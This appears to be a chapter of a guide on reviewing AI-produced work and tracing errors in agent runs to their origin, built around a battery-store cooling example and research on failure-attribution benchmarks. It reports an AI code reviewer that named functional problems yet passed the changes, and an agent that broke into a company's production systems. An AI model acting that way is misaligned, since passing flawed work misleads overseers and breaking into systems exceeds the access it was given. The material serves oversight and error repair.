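Whether work gets reviewed may depend more on its volume than on whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI software projects, people reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the AI-written ones. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell below 30%. A team that can't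 review everything should choose in advance what to review, based on how much other work depends on it, much as it would when sampling citations. Otherwise, what gets reviewed will depend on how busy the reviewers are.

Automated reviewers can do part of the checking, but someone has to respond to their comments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific functional problem and passed the change anyway, compared with 106 in which it passed the change without raising any concern. The model may have treated the behaviour in question as outside the task's requirements. This resembles the failed agent runs in which agents had contradicting evidence and carried on. A gate should therefore stay closed until a person has resolved each named problem or recorded why it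 doesn't matter.

A team can test its reviewers by planting a few known errors in documents and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Litvak did. The planted errors should include missing conditions as well as wrong numbers. Before the next stage begins, the team should remove any that the reviewers missed.

### Two checks for the battery store

Suppose that the battery store's team can pay for two checks. It does not yet know about the 47 °C, so it has to guard against several possible mistakes. It estimates a 20% chance of a false number in the requirements, a 10% chance of a missing condition, such as the extra heat from old cells, and a 5% chance of a mistake in the heat calculation. Each would cost €100,000 if it went unnoticed until the store was running, €40,000 if somebody found it between the cooler order and the investment decision, and almost nothing before the order. These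 figures are invented, like the ones in the table:

| Possible check | Price | Uses original sources | Finds a false number | Finds a missing condition | Finds a calculation mistake | Expected saving after price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the source of every number before the heat calculation | €500 | Yes | 90% | 10% | 0% | €18,500 |
| Have a second AI model read the requirements | €50 | No | 30% | 20% | 0% | €7,950 |
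| Repeat the heat calculation from the same requirements | €300 | No | 0% | 0% | 90% | €4,200 |
| Size the cooler again from the brief and original data, before the order | €2,000 | Yes | 80% | 50% | 90% | €23,500 |
| Test the cooler at the site's highest recorded temperature, before the investment decision | €6,000 | Yes | 95% | 50% | 95% | €11,250 |

For opening the sources, the calculation is

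€100,000 × (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1) − €500 = €18,500

The hot test finds the most mistakes but comes after the order, so each one it finds saves only €60,000.

The best pair is opening the sources and sizing the cooler again. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 98% of false numbers, 55% of missing conditions and 90% of calculation mistakes:

€100,000 × (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.9) − €2,500 = €27,100

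With these estimates, adding the hot test to the new sizing instead would cost more than it saved. The same pair would still be the best choice even if the supplier took back an undersized cooler for free. But the calculation includes only money. If overheated cells could start a fire that injures someone, the team should pay for the hot test as well, whatever its budget for other checks.

The €27,100 saving also depends on keeping the two checks independent. If the engineer who repeats the cooler sizing uses the same climate table as the person who checked the sources, both may miss that it is for the wrong town. In the worst case, the two together find only 90% of false numbers and save €25,500. The team should therefore give this engineer the brief but not the draft requirements or the first heat calculation, and let them find the weather records themselves. If the two cooler sizes differ,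 someone has to explain the difference before the buyer places the order.

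## Tracing an error to its origin and repairing what depends on it

A check that finds a wrong figure shows the team one place where the error appears, but not where it began, what else people have built on it, or whether the same mistake produced other wrong figures. Correcting the figure immediately may erase the evidence the team needs to find out.

### The repair procedure

1. Freeze the affected artifacts. Save copies of the documents and logs as they are, pause any agents still at work, and stop anyone from ordering, approving or publishing on the strength of the wrong figure.
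2. Walk back from the error to its origin.
3. Walk forward from the origin, using a forward query, to everything that depends on it.
4. Sort the dependents into those to recompute, those to re-decide and those to leave alone.
5. Repair them in order, starting nearest the origin, so that nobody recalculates from a figure that is about to change.
6. Confirm that the wrong belief is gone, as well as the wrong figure.

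Suppose an engineer at the battery store finds the 47 °C in the weather records after managers have approved the project:

| Dependent | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heat calculation | Recompute | 1.875 kW per degree |
| Test plan | Recompute and repeat the test | Air at 47 °C, and the old cooler fails |
| Cooler order | Re-decide | A larger cooler, a second one, or less output on hot days |
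| Alarm threshold | Re-decide | A new rule for setting the alarm |
| Investment decision | Re-decide | Approve the higher cost, or stop |
| Fire-exit plan | Leave alone | Nobody used the temperature in it |

A dependent value can simply be recomputed if a sound rule gives the new value. The alarm setting needs more than that, because its rule, "five degrees above the site maximum", now gives 52 °C. In air that hot, even the larger cooler would let cells at full output reach 60 °C, five degrees over their limit, so someone has to reconsider the rule itself. The cooler order also involves a choice, since adding a second cooler of the original size would bring the total to 2 kW per degree and remove 16 kW at 47 °C.

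### Reading the record and searching it by halves

The most thorough way to find an error's origin is to read the record, often several times. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and each pass found evidence that earlier passes had missed.

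With a provenance graph, a reader can follow dependencies backward and skip unrelated steps. Automated tracing still makes mistakes, and *AgentEval* (2026) reports that its tool named the wrong origin in 28% of cases. In 41% of those mistakes, several independent failures had converged at one step, and in another 33% the true origin was at least three steps upstream. Most of the wrong answers were only one link away from the right one, so it is worth checking the steps directly linked to the one such a tool names.

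Searching by halves is faster if the team has saved successive versions of a document. Someone checks the middle version. If it contains the error, the error began in that version or an earlier one. If it doesn't, the error began later. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the first bad version among 1,000 in about ten checks. The method works only if the team can test for the error reliably and the error stays in the document once it has entered. If an editor removed the 40 °C and a colleague later put it back, the search could end at the colleague's version.

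A model that searches an agent's run by halves usually has no test to show which half contains the error's origin, so it must judge from the text. One wrong choice permanently discards the correct step. Searching a 128-step run takes seven choices, so a model that chose correctly 80% of the time would find the origin in 0.8^7, or 21%, of cases. On LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues' collection of long failed runs, this method found the exact step 3.4% of the time.

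### Asking a model to name the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When benchmark to find out whether models could take over this work. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 126 of them with at most ten steps and 58 with up to 130. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. GPT-4o then tried to match their labels in three ways:

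| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Judge one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Search by halves | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These are averages over short and long runs, with and without the task's correct answer. The paper's headline figures of 53.5% and 14.2% come from two methods. Reading the whole run identified the step less often than guessing did.

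Results have improved a lot since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the long ones. Judging from the percentages, they used only about 63 short and 28 long runs, so a single long run changes the result by nearly four points.

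Choosing which steps the model reads also helps. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter called DuoTrace on successful runs. It selects the 20% of steps that look least normal, and a language model then examines those steps and their neighbours. This raised an existing method's score from 41.9% to 50.0% across all 184 runs.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works back through hand-overs between agents and through recurring numbers or phrases. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method found 46.2% of the steps, compared with 28.3% when the model read everything at once. But recurring text would not connect "40 °C" to "1 kW per degree", so the method would need a recorded hand-over to trace the cooler order back to the false temperature.

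Two other tests show how much the result depends on the runs. For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 runs, of which 443 ended in a plausible but false answer. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of those 443. Mistakes in using tools were the hardest to locate, and the proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them. The abstract reads as if this were Gemini's own score, which was 14.6%. The models date from 2025, and the researchers had dropped runs on which four models agreed, so current models may do better on ordinary runs. *TripletAD* (2026) cites a much higher best score, 73.9%, on text runs from Who&When Pro, whose makers planted one error at a known step in each otherwise correct run.

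| Benchmark | Failed runs | Best exact-step result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 50.0% | DuoTrace with an existing method |
| AgentHallu | 443 | 41.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard prompt |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 24.1% | The benchmark makers' own method |

An exact match is a strict standard for LongRCA Bench, where two people chose the same step only 40% of the time. Small differences between methods also mean little. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report a gain of 3.45 points over earlier work on the 58 long Who&When runs, a difference of two runs. A rule can also score high without reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of customer-service runs.

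When tracing an error to its origin, models often name a step that is too late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, point out that an early mistake can look harmless while the failed retries it causes look much worse. Their method scores each step for signs of error and passes part of a later step's score back to the steps it relied on. With a small open model, it found the origin in 47.6% of short runs and 34.5% of long runs, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best competing method.

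Models also tend to settle on the first plausible cause. When Raj and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read, its F1 score for classifying the root cause of 50 very long runs rose from 0.471 to 0.608. Asking it just to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479. GPT-5.5 improved equally with either instruction, and on short runs models often abandoned correct answers during the extra rounds. A team should ask for new evidence when the log is long, and treat the model's answer as a starting point for reading the log.

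### Replaying with one step corrected

A replay tests whether a suspected step caused an error by correcting that step, keeping everything before it and rerunning what follows. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) accepts a step as the root cause only if the rerun turns the wrong answer into a right one. To save computation, Liao and colleagues have a model predict the effect of the correction without rerunning the work, which leaves the effect unconfirmed.

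*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model pick out the step it suspected had caused a failure and rewrite the plan or instruction there before the agents continued. This rescued 18% of failed attempts on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% in a different agent system with different tasks. Only 30% to 60% of the suspected causes could be confirmed or ruled out, because a run can also fail again if the correction is poor or the agents can't carry it out.

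A single success after a correction doesn't prove that the corrected step caused the failure either, because agents' results vary. In Shen and colleagues' study, plain restarts from the beginning succeeded 39% of the time. A team should replay the run several times with the correction and several times without it. Eight successes in ten with it and three in ten without it would suggest that the suspected step caused the failure.

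### Why the earliest wrong step may not be the decisive one

Who&When calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and takes the earliest such error as the cause. Its formal definition assumes that everything after the correction goes right. In a real replay, the agents may make another mistake, or the documents may already contain one.

Suppose the battery store's requirements had two errors: the 40 °C figure and a missing line about old cells, which raise the heat to 18 kW. Correcting only the temperature gives a cooler of 1.875 kW per degree, which removes 15 kW at 47 °C. Correcting only the heat gives 18 kW ÷ 15 degrees = 1.2 kW per degree, which removes 9.6 kW at 47 °C. The cells overheat either way, so the team has to replay the design with both errors corrected together, because correcting one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither caused the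 overheating.

Sometimes any one of several different corrections can rescue the same run. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which the agents made four attempts at the task, each with its own strategy and possible errors. They reviewed 29 of the labels in the Who&When benchmark and considered 14 uncertain. GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of the low scores on this benchmark are probably due to uncertain labels.

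To repair an error's effects, the team should trace forward from the earliest wrong statement that nobody has corrected, even if a later step was decisive. In the battery store, anyone who starts from the cooler order will miss the alarm threshold.

### Tracking which assumptions support each conclusion

Tracing forward from a false assumption finds the conclusions that used it, but some of those conclusions may have other support. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a way to identify them. A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a program that records the reasons for another program's conclusions. De Kleer's version stores, with each conclusion, the sets of assumptions that are each enough to support it. The conclusion stands as long as at least one set contains no assumption found to be false.

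Take four assumptions about the battery store:

- T: the outside air never exceeds 40 °C.
- H: the cells never produce more than 15 kW.
- C: the control cabinet works in air of up to 45 °C.
- R: air conditioning keeps the control room, where the cabinet stands, at 25 °C.

The cells' 55 °C limit is a fixed requirement, so it does not appear in the sets.

| Conclusion | Sets that suffice | When T is false |
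|---|---|---|
| A cooler of 1 kW per degree is enough | {T, H} | Falls |
| The cabinet will not overheat | {T, C} or {C, R} | Stands, because {C, R} is intact |
| The store can run at full output all year | {T, H, C} | Falls |

The last conclusion needs both of the others. The system finds its sets by combining each set for the cooler with each set for the cabinet, which gives {T, H, C} and {T, H, C, R}. It drops the larger one because the smaller is enough. When the weather records contradict T, the system deletes every set that contains T. The remaining sets show that the cabinet still has support, whereas a suspect link would have flagged it for review.

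A conclusion that "falls" has lost its support but may still be true. The result also depends on complete records. If an engineer sized the air conditioning for outside air of 40 °C, R depends on T, and the cabinet's second set offers no independent support.

Each added assumption doubles the number of possible sets of assumptions, so 20 assumptions allow more than a million sets. Keeping only the smallest sufficient sets usually helps, but a team working by hand should do this only for conclusions that support an order, a safety limit or a decision.

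### Restore, regenerate or start again

| Approach | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a version from before the origin | Errors caught quickly, before anything left the team | The same error returns |
| Regenerate only the dependents | Projects with good links | An unrecorded dependent keeps the error |
| Redo everything | Small projects, or ones with no usable links | High cost and new errors |

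Restoring a saved version is quick, but it discards sound work done since then. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. If the battery store's assistant goes back to before it opened the climate table, it will probably open the same table again unless someone changes its instructions.

Selective regeneration, which Wu's tool applies to program code, preserves the most work but misses any dependent that isn't in the record. If each of six dependents has a 10% chance of being absent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. Full rework avoids that problem but gives a model more chances to make new mistakes. If each rewritten artifact has a 2% chance of containing a new error, rewriting 40 of them has a 55% chance of introducing at least one, compared with 11% for rewriting six. For most projects, it makes sense to regenerate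 the known dependents, then search the other artifacts for the old figure and numbers derived from it.

### What nobody can undo

If the buyer has already ordered the small cooler, restoring the file does not cancel the order. The buyer has to phone the supplier and may have to pay a fee or find a use for the cooler. Readers may also have acted on a published decision, so the correction should name the wrong claim and the conclusions that changed, and the team should send it directly to anyone known to have relied on the old version.

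Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. But an agent rewrites its request, and the new wording may produce a different key. Before restarting an agent, someone should list every order, payment and message it has sent, and block it from sending more until they have compared the list with the outside systems' records.

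### When the number changes and the belief remains

One run in LongRCA Bench shows how a partial repair can look complete. An agent planning a trip mistook nightly lodging prices for the total price of two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but not the lodging total, so the budget in the final plan was still wrong.

The battery store could fail in the same way. Someone replaces 40 °C with 47 °C in the requirements, the engineer resizes the cooler, and all the documents match. But if the climate table for the wrong town stays in the project's sources as if it described the site, the next agent may take the winter minimum from it and order heaters that are too small.

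To confirm that the belief is gone, the team can:

- Search documents, prompts, spreadsheets and agents' stored notes for 40 °C, 1 kW per degree and the 45 °C alarm.
- List everything else that came from the same table and check it against the site's own records.
- Ask an agent that uses the project's stored notes a new question that depends on the belief, such as how cold the site gets, and see which source it opens.
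- Run the revised cooling test on the old cooler, which should now fail.

Such checks are still rare in research on tracing errors to their origin. Luo and colleagues, for example, leave open whether identifying the step where an error began leads to a repair that works.
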